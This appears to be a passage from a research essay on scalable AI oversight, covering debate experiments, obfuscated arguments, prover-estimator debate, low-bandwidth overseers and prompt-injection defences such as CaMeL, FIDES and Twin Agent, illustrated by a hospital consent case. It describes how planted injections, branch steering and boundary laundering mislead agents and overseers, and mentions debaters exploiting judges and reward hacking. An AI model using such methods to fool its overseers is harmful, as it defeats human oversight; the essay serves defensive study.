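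When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the advocate of the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. These errors are failures of the second premise. Judges who could request context by questioning the debaters after each round were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript.

A lone advocate misleads judges partly by leaving out evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many errors in earlier consultancies with human judges arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues found that optimizing a lone advocate to be more persuasive made judges less accurate, while optimizing both debaters in the same way made judges more accurate.

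*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks with other models. On the three tasks with a hidden article, debate beat both consultancy and answering without the article for every judge except the weakest, which did no better with debate than without help. Every judge did best when it read the article itself. On tasks with nothing hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Debate therefore seems to help mainly by giving the judge evidence it lacks, which is what a low-bandwidth overseer needs from it.

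However, these judges were not low-bandwidth in Christiano's sense. Khan and colleagues' transcripts could run to 900 words, which is about 3,000 to 6,400 bits even at the low rates for running text. That is more than a hundred times the limit Christiano thought was probably safe. The experiments show that a judge can do well while seeing only a small fraction of a document, but that fraction is still long enough to hold a persuasive argument.

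Most newer experiments use judges who know less or reason less well than the debaters, instead of hiding a text from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people on little-known scientific and technical topics, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single advocate stayed about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When several people judged together and the group weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

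On questions with two possible answers, 57.6% is still close to the 50% expected from guessing, and far below the 88% that people reached with verified quotations. The studies also used different topics and debaters, so they don't isolate the effect of the quotations. Among language model judges, debate improved GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that when judges can see the whole problem, debate helps only if the debater is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

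Most of these studies prompted existing models to argue rather than training them to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did train them, using rewards from an AI judge. Carro and colleagues describe it as the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in its grader. They also cite a study in which debaters trained on mathematics became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge.

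### When nobody can find the flaw

The second premise fails more seriously when the honest advocate knows that the other side is wrong but can't find the error. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes this happening when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument with a few false steps, without knowing which steps were false. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A judge who checked a random step would almost always find it correct, as with an honest argument.

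Their simplest example concerns a large number that is known not to be prime but that nobody can factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some value X, and none above X. One of these claims must be false. The honest debater would have to learn something about the factors to say which, and doing so repeatedly as the range narrowed would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate in practice, but said they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

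To defend an answer, an advocate can choose a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argue that the subclaim implies the answer, and repeat. Eventually the advocate is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove anything.

Honest arguments could be long and fragile too. One tree already had around 30 claims when it was less than half complete. The two sides' largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side. Barnes and Christiano also thought that experts are justified in being 90% sure of many things even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument a layperson could check. An experienced nurse who feels that a withdrawal of consent looks wrong may be in this position.

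The problem hardly arises with 40 records. If the "refuse" advocate claims that nothing in the file undermines the withdrawal, the opponent can point to record 31. But suppose the file is a lifetime of notes, and the patient's behavior over the years makes them very unlikely to shut out their sister. Both advocates might be confident that something is wrong with the withdrawal, yet neither could name a record that shows it. The "refuse" advocate could then offer the notes year by year, and the judge would find nothing wrong in any year they checked.

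### What prover-estimator debate proves

The original theory of debate gave the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, drop that assumption and change the honest opponent's job. The opponent no longer has to locate the error, and only has to give sensible probabilities. The protocol works as follows:

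1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states how likely it thinks "yes" is.
2. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the number is too high or too low. It then splits that subclaim in turn.
5. The prover earns a reward if the estimator's new numbers conflict with the old one in the direction it predicted. At the last level, a human judgment replaces the estimator's numbers.

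A prover can't benefit from a flaw that it can't find. Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and nobody, including the prover, can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the error the same way again, the estimator is off by 0.01.

The theorem has two parts. If *d* is the number of levels of splitting and ρ measures how fragile the argument is:

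honest prover's expected reward ≥ 1 / ρ<sup>d+1</sup>

any prover's average reward ≤ (share of answers that are right) / ρ<sup>d+1</sup> + a small error

The first line holds against every possible estimator, while the second holds against a suitable estimator that uses not much more computation than the prover. A prover that answers 80% of questions correctly can therefore get at most about 80% of the reward a fully honest one could get, so training on this reward should favor correct answers.

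The guarantee for the honest prover assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim it raises and that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem that three of the authors found and corrected.

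If an argument is unstable, the honest prover may lose, but the protection against false arguments remains. The results hold on average over many questions, so they don't guarantee the right verdict in any one debate. They assume that the human judgments at the bottom are correct and that training reaches the right equilibrium. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one needs the true answers, so nobody could run it. Whether ordinary training would find one is an open question.

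Stability fits some value judgments much better than others. A judgment that weighs many independent signs of what a patient wants resembles the drug example. Stability fits poorly with the claim that none of 40 records undermines the withdrawal. If each record has a 1% chance of being the exception, the claim could be wrong up to 40% of the time, so ρ is 40. Repeatedly halving the file lowers ρ to 2 at each step but takes six steps. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ<sup>d</sup>, which here is 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, so it would be easier to read the 40 records.

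Moral holism makes claims of this kind hard to avoid, because a single further fact can cancel a reason. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that we should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgments, which seems right. They describe rejecting such arguments as erring on the side of safety. But in the hospital case, rejecting the argument for "refuse" doesn't settle what to do with the letter, and if the default is to send it, rejecting the argument is the dangerous error.

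### Whether a value judgment has a pixel

In the image game, the judge can check the last claim without knowing anything else about the picture. Some last claims about the discharge letter can be checked the same way. For example, a program can check whether record 31 says that the partner signed the form. But the advocates may agree on every word of both records and still disagree about whether a withdrawal that a partner signed should count at all.

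This happens even with pictures. In one game with photographs of cats and dogs, a player revealed a dark gray pixel and called it part of the pupil. The pixel was the color described, so there was no lie to catch. The opponent won the point by revealing an almost black pixel next to it, which was the real pupil. The player who reported this also thought it was basically impossible to prove with one pixel that an animal has whiskers.

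Barnes and Christiano ran into a related problem, in which every claim in an argument is correct but the claims together mislead. They added a question to each round about which answer is better given these claims and answers, so the honest debater could attack the implication directly. For a value judgment, most of the difficulty is in answering that question, since a judge can do so only by weighing the facts together.

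Advocates could try to end on something more checkable, such as a line in the hospital's consent policy or an earlier statement by the patient. This works when both sides accept that the policy or statement settles the matter. The closest thing to a pixel in this case is the patient's own answer about whether they withdrew consent. One phone call would get it, so "ask the patient" is the right verdict. A debate about what the file shows can miss that verdict because the answer is outside the file.

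Experiments on contested questions have not yet tested this. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had debaters quote and cite sources for a judge who might have limited access to the evidence, a setup close to this one. But the claims were factual, so each had a right answer.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, including moral ones, for which neither the judge nor the debaters had an answer key. Models argued more persuasively for the side they already favored. If two copies of one model debate the discharge letter, the copy assigned the verdict the model already leans toward may therefore have an advantage unrelated to the records. Carro and colleagues also had their debaters write at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges may favor whoever speaks second.

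Without an answer key, a study can measure which side persuades the judge but not how much of the competence gap the debate closes. To measure that, researchers could take files like the patient's, keep those on which a panel of careful readers agrees, and show the judge only the records that the advocates choose. They would have to include cases in which neither advocate defends the right verdict.

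## What references and requests expose to an attacker

References, requests and advocates all bring more of a case to the overseer, and anyone who can write in the file can use them to reach the overseer too. In the discharge-letter case, suppose the patient's partner signed the withdrawal form without permission and can also add notes to the file. The partner wants the hospital to refuse the sister without phoning the patient. How much these repairs help the partner depends partly on how well splitting worked as a defence before they were added.

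### Why splitting should make attacks harder to find

Christiano measured the complexity of a question in bits, as k = −log<sub>2</sub> µ, where µ is the chance that a random draw produces the question. He imagined drawing a question by picking at random among harmless ways of thinking one up, such as typing a random string or asking about an event in his life. A 27-bit question comes up about once in 10<sup>8</sup> draws.

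In these units, his rule for a question with N subquestions becomes:

k(subquestion) ≤ k(parent) + log<sub>2</sub>(2N) − bits left out

The bits a split leaves out measure how hard it is to guess the parent from the subquestion. If the parent accounts for 1/256 of the probability of all the questions that lead to the subquestion, the split has left out eight bits. With N = 16 subquestions, a split must leave out log<sub>2</sub>(2N) = 5 bits: four for picking one of the 16, and one because only half of all draws start from another question. A split that leaves out eight bits therefore gains at least three, while one that leaves out four isn't guaranteed to gain any. Getting from 100 bits down to 27 could take 25 eight-bit splits in a row.

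Christiano tried the idea on some imagined weaknesses. In one, an overseer fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. A group of copies could work out the meaning of a message containing the phrase without any single copy seeing the whole phrase, as with the sentence about undisciplined children.

In a harder version, the overseer fails if it merely thinks of the phrase, so a copy that reads "not playing so" might fail by guessing the rest. The copies can't avoid a phrase they don't know is dangerous, but they can act partly at random so that an outsider can't choose the exact sentences they write to one another. The attacker then has to create a situation where the copies are likely to produce the phrase themselves, which Christiano thought would be quite a bit harder. He accepted that none of this helps if the trigger is as common as "one more".

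An unreasonably compelling argument is a different problem, because the group eventually has to judge the argument as well as read its words. Christiano counted an argument as unreasonable if a person who fully understood how it had persuaded them would think it shouldn't have. This suggests a test in which the copies judge the argument in small steps, record each step, and then ask whether those steps should have persuaded anyone.

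The test fails if the record of judging an argument is as convincing as the argument itself, the record of judging that record is convincing too, and so on without end. Such an argument is a fixed point, and it would limit the whole method because further rounds of amplification would never make an attack harder to find than this one argument. Christiano struggled to construct a plausible example, and he suspected that an argument that survives every such review persuades people for reasons they would endorse.

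I find that less comforting for value judgments.

The partner could argue that the patient withdrew consent in writing and that hospitals must respect written withdrawals. Each step would look sound at every level of review, because the flaw is a fact that the argument leaves out.

Christiano's last example was a question that people answer by intuition and cannot analyze further. Some of these intuitions are unreliable. For example, a thought experiment about torture can make a person panic and answer irrationally. An attacker could construct a case whose verdict depends on an unreliable intuition. Value judgments probably depend on questions that can only be answered by intuition more often than most other work does.

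### What an opened record puts back

"Who signed [a]?" is a simple question because thousands of cases lead to it. But once a copy opens [a], it sees a particular form that few other cases would show it, so opening the reference restores the bits of information that the split left out.

Suppose that every question and every record comes from a set of 10<sup>8</sup> texts, the size that Christiano thought probably safe. The number of different views then grows quickly:

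| What the overseer has in view | Possible views | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 10<sup>8</sup> | 27 |
| The question and one record | 10<sup>16</sup> | 53 |
| The question and three records | 10<sup>32</sup> | 106 |
| The question and three yes-or-no reports | 8 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 30 |

Opening three records takes the overseer past 10<sup>30</sup>, which Christiano thought fairly unsafe. Real records are worse, since a single ten-word sentence from the hospital file already exceeds it.

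These are counts of possible views, and an attacker may be able to produce only a few of them. A partner who wrote one of the three records can choose among 10<sup>8</sup> versions of it, with the rest of the view fixed, while a partner who wrote all three can choose among 10<sup>24</sup> combinations. So it matters a great deal how many of the opened records one hostile author wrote, and an overseer can't tell that from the records' length.

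### Where an attacker can act

The partner might write a hostile note, influence how someone files it, steer the overseer's choice of records, or exploit the way the group combines its answers.

Fresh copies are the main defence against hostile content. The copy that opens the partner's note may stop judging honestly, but the overseer who asked sees only that copy's report. The drawback, as with on-demand context, is that no copy sees records 12 and 31 side by side.

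A report in free text could still carry the attack to the copy that combines the answers. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows only typed answers, meaning numbers, yes or no, and choices from a fixed list. In its shopping example, one model reads each customer review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. There are 121 possible pairs, so each review passes at most about seven bits to the model that decides what to buy. The range has to be small because a whole number without an upper limit could carry any number of bits.

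Typed answers can't express a worry that nobody foresaw, such as the one raised by the changed locks. They can also be false, since a dishonest answer of 10 still fits the required type. Jacob and colleagues place misleading content outside the scope of their defence.

An attacker can exploit the rule for combining answers even if every answer is true. If the group counts objections, the partner could add ten notes that each record a small, genuine complaint about the sister. The group could count authors instead of notes, provided it knows who wrote what, but then ten separate observations by one careful nurse would count only once.

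Provenance, or knowing who wrote what, also protects labels. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro compare two commands for copying a file. One receives the file names as text, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. The other receives the files already open and needs no further access. They recommend the second kind of reference, which combines a thing's name with the permission and means to reach it, and which no program can create from a number.

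By that standard, "see record 31" at the end of record 12 is only text. The partner could also write "see record 17" and lead the overseer to another of the partner's notes. If only a trusted clerk can create references, the partner can't do this, but the honest cross-references that hospital staff have written also stop working until the clerk converts them.

Randomized requests limit how far an attacker can steer the overseer's reading. Suppose an attack works only if the overseer reads three of the partner's notes together. An index influenced by the partner could lead the overseer to all three every time, but an overseer who opens five of the 40 records at random will see all three only about once in a thousand cases. Random selection also means the overseer hardly ever finds records 12 and 31 together, which is a drawback.

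Combining the index with random openings helps a little. If the partner has kept record 31 out of the index, leaving two entries under "consent", the overseer can open those two and use its other three openings on random picks from the remaining 38 records. It then finds record 31 about 8% of the time. It would need 19 random openings for an even chance.

### Planning without reading the data

Software that acts for a user, such as an assistant that reads and sends email, already faces attacks of this kind. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in a web page, message or file that a language model follows as if the user had written it. Several defences resemble meta-execution, because the model that chooses the actions handles untrusted text only by reference.

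One of these is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it divides the work:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a complete program.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores whatever the tools return in variables. The planning model never sees their contents.
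3. When the program needs something read, a second model reads it. This model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy.

For the last step, each value has tags that record where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The system guarantees that untrusted text can't add a step to the program. A note in the hospital file could not make the system email the file to a stranger, because the planning model finished the program before anyone opened the file.

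*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that is closer to on-demand context. Its planner works one step at a time and may open a variable, but opening untrusted text marks the planner's whole context as untrusted. A policy then blocks consequential actions such as payments. Instead of opening the text, the planner can have a separate model answer a yes-or-no question about it. Costa and colleagues reason that such an answer gives the text at most one bit of influence, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

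They tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted injections. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended planner and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. The cost in completed tasks varied with the kind of work:

| Tasks | Share whose steps depend on what the data says | Completed without defence | Completed by FIDES |
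|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 42.9% | 93.3% | 47.6% |

FIDES lost the most where the right steps depended most on the data. That is a bad sign for value judgments, since the right verdict on the letter depends entirely on the file's contents. But the test left out the yes-or-no answers, the feature most useful for such cases, and newer models use variables better than GPT-4o did.

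*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES. PRUDENTIA tells the planner about the policies, so that it opens text only when it has to, and lets it ask a person to vouch for a text before opening it. With o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without human help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

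Once PRUDENTIA opens one untrusted text, it opens all the others too, because its view is already untrusted and hiding the rest would gain nothing. Christiano's count implies that hiding the rest does help, since each further record multiplies the number of possible attacks. PRUDENTIA can use its rule because a policy still blocks dangerous actions afterwards. An overseer whose verdict is itself the consequential action has no such later check, so it would have to stop opening texts at that point or hand the case to someone else.

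### Short hints as a security assumption

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes the recent defence closest to Christiano's original assumption. One agent reads the untrusted text and passes short hints to a second agent, which sees only those hints and is the only one able to act. Each hint is based on what the second agent has done so far and contains only what it needs next. Hu and colleagues observed that successful injections against the latest models tend to be long, and they assume that a short hint is unlikely to fool the acting agent while also getting past a detector that screens each hint.

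| Test and model | Defence | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | None | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | No hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hints of up to 200 characters | 62.9% | 0.1% |

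CaMeL had three attempts at each task instead of its usual ten, which lowered its score by about four percentage points. Even allowing for that, the hints kept nearly all of the competence that CaMeL lost.

A hundred characters of ordinary English carry roughly 60 to 130 bits at Shannon's rates for running text, which is around Christiano's upper guess and far above his lower one. Attackers need not write ordinary English, and they may get to send a hint at every step. So these results suggest that current models withstand more than Christiano was willing to assume for people, but they don't show where the limit is. When Hu and colleagues increased the length of the hints from 50 to 200 characters, the models completed more tasks, but attacks also succeeded more often. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

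In a harder test, the attacker fully controlled the agent that wrote the hints. The acting agent carried out the harmful action in 11 of 232 cases, or 4.7%. In five reruns of each of those 11 cases, it never did so again. This looks more like Christiano's bad luck than an attack that works every time, so voting among several runs should help. But 55 reruns are few. If each had a 4.7% chance of failure, there would still be about a 7% chance of seeing no failures.

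### Trees of agents

Amplification relies on copies calling other copies, and CaMeL's guarantee does not automatically extend to those calls. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a tree of three agents, each of which ran CaMeL. The top agent asked one agent for data and included the result in its instructions to the other. The receiving agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, including an instruction that an outsider had planted in the data. Private data left the system even though every agent had followed its own rules.

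They call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any tree with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data allows some request that lets the data shape another agent's plan.

Their fix, multi-CaMeL, passes untrusted values by reference. When one agent calls another, it sends an instruction and, separately, a set of variables whose contents the second agent's planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the planted attacks were probably too weak to test the strongest models properly.

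On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two, so the drop is evidently smaller for models that plan better.

Most of the failures happened because the planner had fixed its plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a result showed that another step was needed, but the program had no way to add it. The record about the changed locks would cause this kind of failure. In other cases, an agent couldn't find the data it was asked for and returned something similar, and the program carried on. A hospital system might likewise ask who signed the withdrawal form and receive the signature from the lost-property form.

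### What the guarantees leave uncovered

A CaMeL program can contain branches, and untrusted data can decide which one runs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) use the term "branch steering" for attacks that deliberately exploit this. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Because the planner can't see the screen, it has to prepare for everything the screen might show. Its programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of agents whose planners could see the screen.

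At each branch, a second model answers a yes-or-no question about the screen. A false answer sends the program down a path the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues tested two kinds of cross-check, one against the page's underlying code and one with a second model, and found ways past both. They expect any defence here to be probabilistic.

Branch steering is most of the danger for an overseer, whereas for an agent that acts on a computer it is the risk left over once the main danger has gone. The program for the discharge letter has three branches, "send", "refuse" and "ask", and the partner only needs to get the hospital to take the "refuse" branch. A false record that the patient signed the form would do this without breaking any rule.

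*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reduces the damage by listing which operations each branch may perform. In one test, 14 of 19 attacks succeeded without approved lists of a site's operations and none succeeded with them, while every legitimate task still worked. This stops a branch from doing something outside the plan. It would not help the hospital, because sending, refusing and asking are all permitted.

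Provenance tags can also miss a file's influence, especially when a value depends on something missing from the file. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL's interpreter does not track some values' dependence on a branch the program did not take. Suppose the hospital's program starts with "objection: no" and changes this to "yes" if it finds a withdrawal in the untrusted file. If someone has hidden the withdrawal, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted tag, even though the file determined it.

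Proofs about these systems mostly concern leaks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent passes if it leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't. For instance, an assistant that sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting passes if an injection can obtain only the calendar, but fails if an injection can obtain a password-reset code.

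Dongol gave computer-checked proofs that an agent passes a security test if, when it first reads untrusted text, its monitor withdraws every tool an injection could use and never restores them. The result covers injections that each trigger a single tool call. If the planner never sees untrusted text, an injection can only corrupt an answer. Dongol leaves out attacks that misdirect an agent without leaking anything, and notes that a monitor that blocks every action would also pass.

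A wrongful refusal to send the letter leaks nothing, so this test would not catch it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) adds a test for unwanted actions and shows that the two tests can give different results. In one of its cases, an injected command starts a calculator program. The system passes the leak test because the command reveals nothing, but it fails the second test because the reference agent would never have run the command. Even the second test would probably miss a false record, because the reference agent would believe it too.

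### Whether fewer bits mean less harm

Typed answers and short hints are meant to limit the damage an attacker can do by allowing only a few bits through. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a leak of only a few bits can still do a lot of damage.

The argument starts from a problem Butler Lampson described in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a program, and the program's owner sees the customer's bill. The program could hide some of the data in the exact amount billed. If nobody can remove such a channel, the usual advice is to limit how many bits each bill can carry. The total leak is then at most the bits per bill times the number of bills.

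Schroeder de Witt accepts that limit on information but denies that it limits harm. If the program and its owner can both reason and share enough background knowledge, each can work out which single fact about the customer would do the most damage. It might be whether the customer has a certain diagnosis. The bill then has to carry only the answer, which may take one bit. A limit on bits supports a limit on harm only if at least one of three exceptions applies:

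1. The sender is not strategic, so it has no reason to pick the most harmful fact.
2. The two parties share too little for them to settle on the same harmful fact.
3. The channel carries less information than the most harmful fact contains.

The third exception is easy to satisfy when harm requires leaking a long record, and much harder when it depends on one yes-or-no fact.

An attacker who wants a particular verdict sends information the other way, into the overseer, so the argument doesn't apply directly, but most of it seems to carry over. The first exception fails because an attacker chooses what to write. It still holds for honest mistakes, which are no more likely to occur where they do the most harm.

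The second exception gives even less protection here than it does for leaks. A leaked bit is useless unless the receiver knows which question it answers, but here the overseer has already set the question and what follows from each answer. The partner only has to guess that somebody will ask who signed the form. Asking in unpredictable ways makes this a little harder. If the group asks both "did the patient sign?" and "did someone else sign?", a record that makes every copy say yes produces a contradiction, although a record with a false signature still produces consistent answers.

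The third exception would require a channel too narrow to carry the fact that decides the case, which would also block an honest answer. If the overseer is 90% sure that the patient signed, the true answer carries about 0.47 bits on average, and the repair is useless unless the channel can carry those bits.

Under the harms assumed earlier, one false single-bit answer can do much more harm than another. Suppose the partner signed the form, so that the expected harm is 10 for refusing, 50 for sending and 3 for asking. A false answer about who signed changes the decision from "ask" to "refuse" and adds 7 to the expected harm. A false answer about whether the file contains any withdrawal changes it from "ask" to "send" and adds 47. The first lie only cancels the repair, since the original group of 40 copies refused anyway, but the second produces a worse result than the hospital would have had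 without the repair.

Influence is easier to defend against than leaking in one respect, because the designer chooses which verdicts the overseer can reach but can't change which facts in the customer's data could hurt the customer. If a group that has read only part of a file may refuse or ask but never send, the loss from a false answer in this example is at most 20 instead of 100. The drawback is that the hospital must at least phone the patient even in ordinary cases where the sister should simply have received the letter.

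## Deferring to an overseer who sees the whole case

A low-bandwidth overseer can also settle the routine cases and pass the ones it doubts to a high-bandwidth overseer, who reads the whole file and decides. Nobody then has to work out in advance which records belong together. In the discharge-letter case, the high-bandwidth overseer reads records 12 and 31 within a few minutes of each other, and may wonder about the changed locks and ask the patient in private.

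All of this depends on the case being one that goes up.

### How a case goes up

A fixed rule escalates every case that has a feature people listed beforehand, such as a file that mentions withdrawn consent. A copy that reads only record 12 can apply this rule, so the rule catches the discharge letter even though nobody suspects the form. It misses a file that mentions the changed locks but no withdrawal.

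The overseer can also say how sure it is, and hand over any case where its confidence is below a threshold. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies this to multiple-choice questions. A model gives its answer and a confidence score out of 100. A correction fitted on separate questions turns the score into an estimated chance of being right, and a person handles every question where that estimate is below the threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the model keeps, and risk is the share of kept questions it gets wrong. This method would probably miss the discharge letter, because no copy has any reason for doubt.

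A random draw sends a fixed share of all cases to the overseer, regardless of content. This is wasteful, but it can pick up mistakes that no rule covers and no copy suspected.

### What the flags restore

Take only the cases that need a full view. Let L be the low-bandwidth overseer's accuracy on them, H the high-bandwidth overseer's accuracy, and s the share of them that the low-bandwidth overseer flags. If neither accuracy depends on whether a case was flagged, then:

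accuracy with deferral = s × H + (1 − s) × L

Subtracting L leaves s × (H − L), and dividing that by the whole gap, H − L, leaves s. So the share of the gap restored on these cases equals the share that the low-bandwidth overseer flags.

Suppose s is 0.6, H is 0.95 and L is 0.40. Accuracy with deferral is then 0.57 + 0.16 = 0.73, which recovers 0.33 of the 0.55 gap between L and H, a share of 0.6. A better high-bandwidth overseer would raise the accuracy but would not change that share.

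The flags also create work for the high-bandwidth overseer. Suppose 5% of requests need a full view, and the low-bandwidth overseer wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 requests, it flags 30 of the 50 that need a full view and 95 of the other 950. The high-bandwidth overseer then reads 125 files, or 12.5% of the total, and about three quarters of them are routine. Reading 125 files chosen at random would close only 0.125 of the gap.

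The assumption that accuracy doesn't depend on flagging is convenient but probably false. Ideally, an overseer would flag mostly the cases it would have got wrong. But it might instead flag cases it half understands and would often have got right, and miss the ones it doesn't understand because they look simple. Throughout the table, s is 0.6, the low-bandwidth overseer's average accuracy is 0.40, and the high-bandwidth overseer is right 95% of the time.

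| Low-bandwidth accuracy on flagged cases | On unflagged cases | Accuracy with deferral | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.38 |

The bottom row looks more realistic for value judgments, because an overseer needs some grasp of a problem before it can doubt its own answer.

A low average risk doesn't show that s is high. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* chooses its threshold to give a statistical guarantee on the risk. Suppose the low-bandwidth overseer gets 95% of routine requests right. With the flags above, 6.3% of the verdicts it keeps are wrong. If it flagged none of the 50 requests that need a full view, the figure would be 8.0%. A hospital that had promised to stay below 10% would meet its target either way, even though deferral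 would have restored nothing in the second case.

### Cases that look settled

Deferral based on stated uncertainty works worst when the low-bandwidth overseer doesn't know what it is missing. In a debate about nearly the same problem, Christiano said that an AI trained by amplification would be free to admit ignorance or pass a question to some other process. Wei Dai replied that the AI would still need enough competence to realize when it should do so.

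A commenter in the same discussion stated the requirement more formally, saying that an AI should recognize nearly every action its user would consider high-impact, so that it can check with the user first. The commenter doubted that an AI would learn this reliably from examples, and thought a well-meaning AI would be unsafe without this ability.

Christiano answered that high stakes are usually easy to notice. You need little philosophical skill to see that a binding agreement limiting all your future actions is a big deal, even if judging which agreements are good would take enormous sophistication. Simple questions about whether an action is irreversible and how many resources it uses up would catch most high-stakes decisions. He added that the AI the commenter feared would have to be worse than the machine learning of the time at predicting which cases a person would consider potentially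 catastrophic.

This is a good reply for the decisions he had in mind. It also suggests a fixed rule that copies with very little context could apply, and that can prevent more harm than s implies. Suppose the group would make ten mistakes, seven wrong refusals that each do 20 units of harm and three wrongly sent letters that each do 100. A rule that refers the three letters to the overseer, but none of the refusals, catches 30% of the mistakes but 68% of the harm.

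Small decisions can be irreversible too. A hospital can't take back a letter it has sent, so if it applied the rule strictly, it would pass most requests to the overseer who sees the whole case, because it grants most of them. It would not pass on the refusal in the discharge-letter case, because the sister can always ask again, though by then she may have given the wrong tablets.

Christiano also accepted that an AI might not recognize a decision as morally important. His example was an AI that runs simulations of minds without realizing that the minds could suffer. Such a computation doesn't look irreversible, and its only obvious cost is electricity. Wei Dai also questioned why it was so implausible that an AI would be very capable in some areas and very poor in others, when nobody yet knew what copies working on small inputs could do. Models have become far better at spotting dangerous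 decisions since that exchange in 2018, but they do it from a description of the whole decision, and a copy that sees one record may not know that a decision is being made.

### Learning when to hand over

*Act or Escalate?* gives the standard rule for a decision-maker who knows its own accuracy. It should hand over a case when its chance of being right is below this threshold:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a mistake)

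If a review counts as a loss of 0.5 units and a wrong refusal as a loss of 20, the threshold is 97.5%. The overseer in the earlier calculation was only 95% sure that refusing was right, so it should hand the case over. An overseer who never considered that somebody else might have signed would refuse instead.

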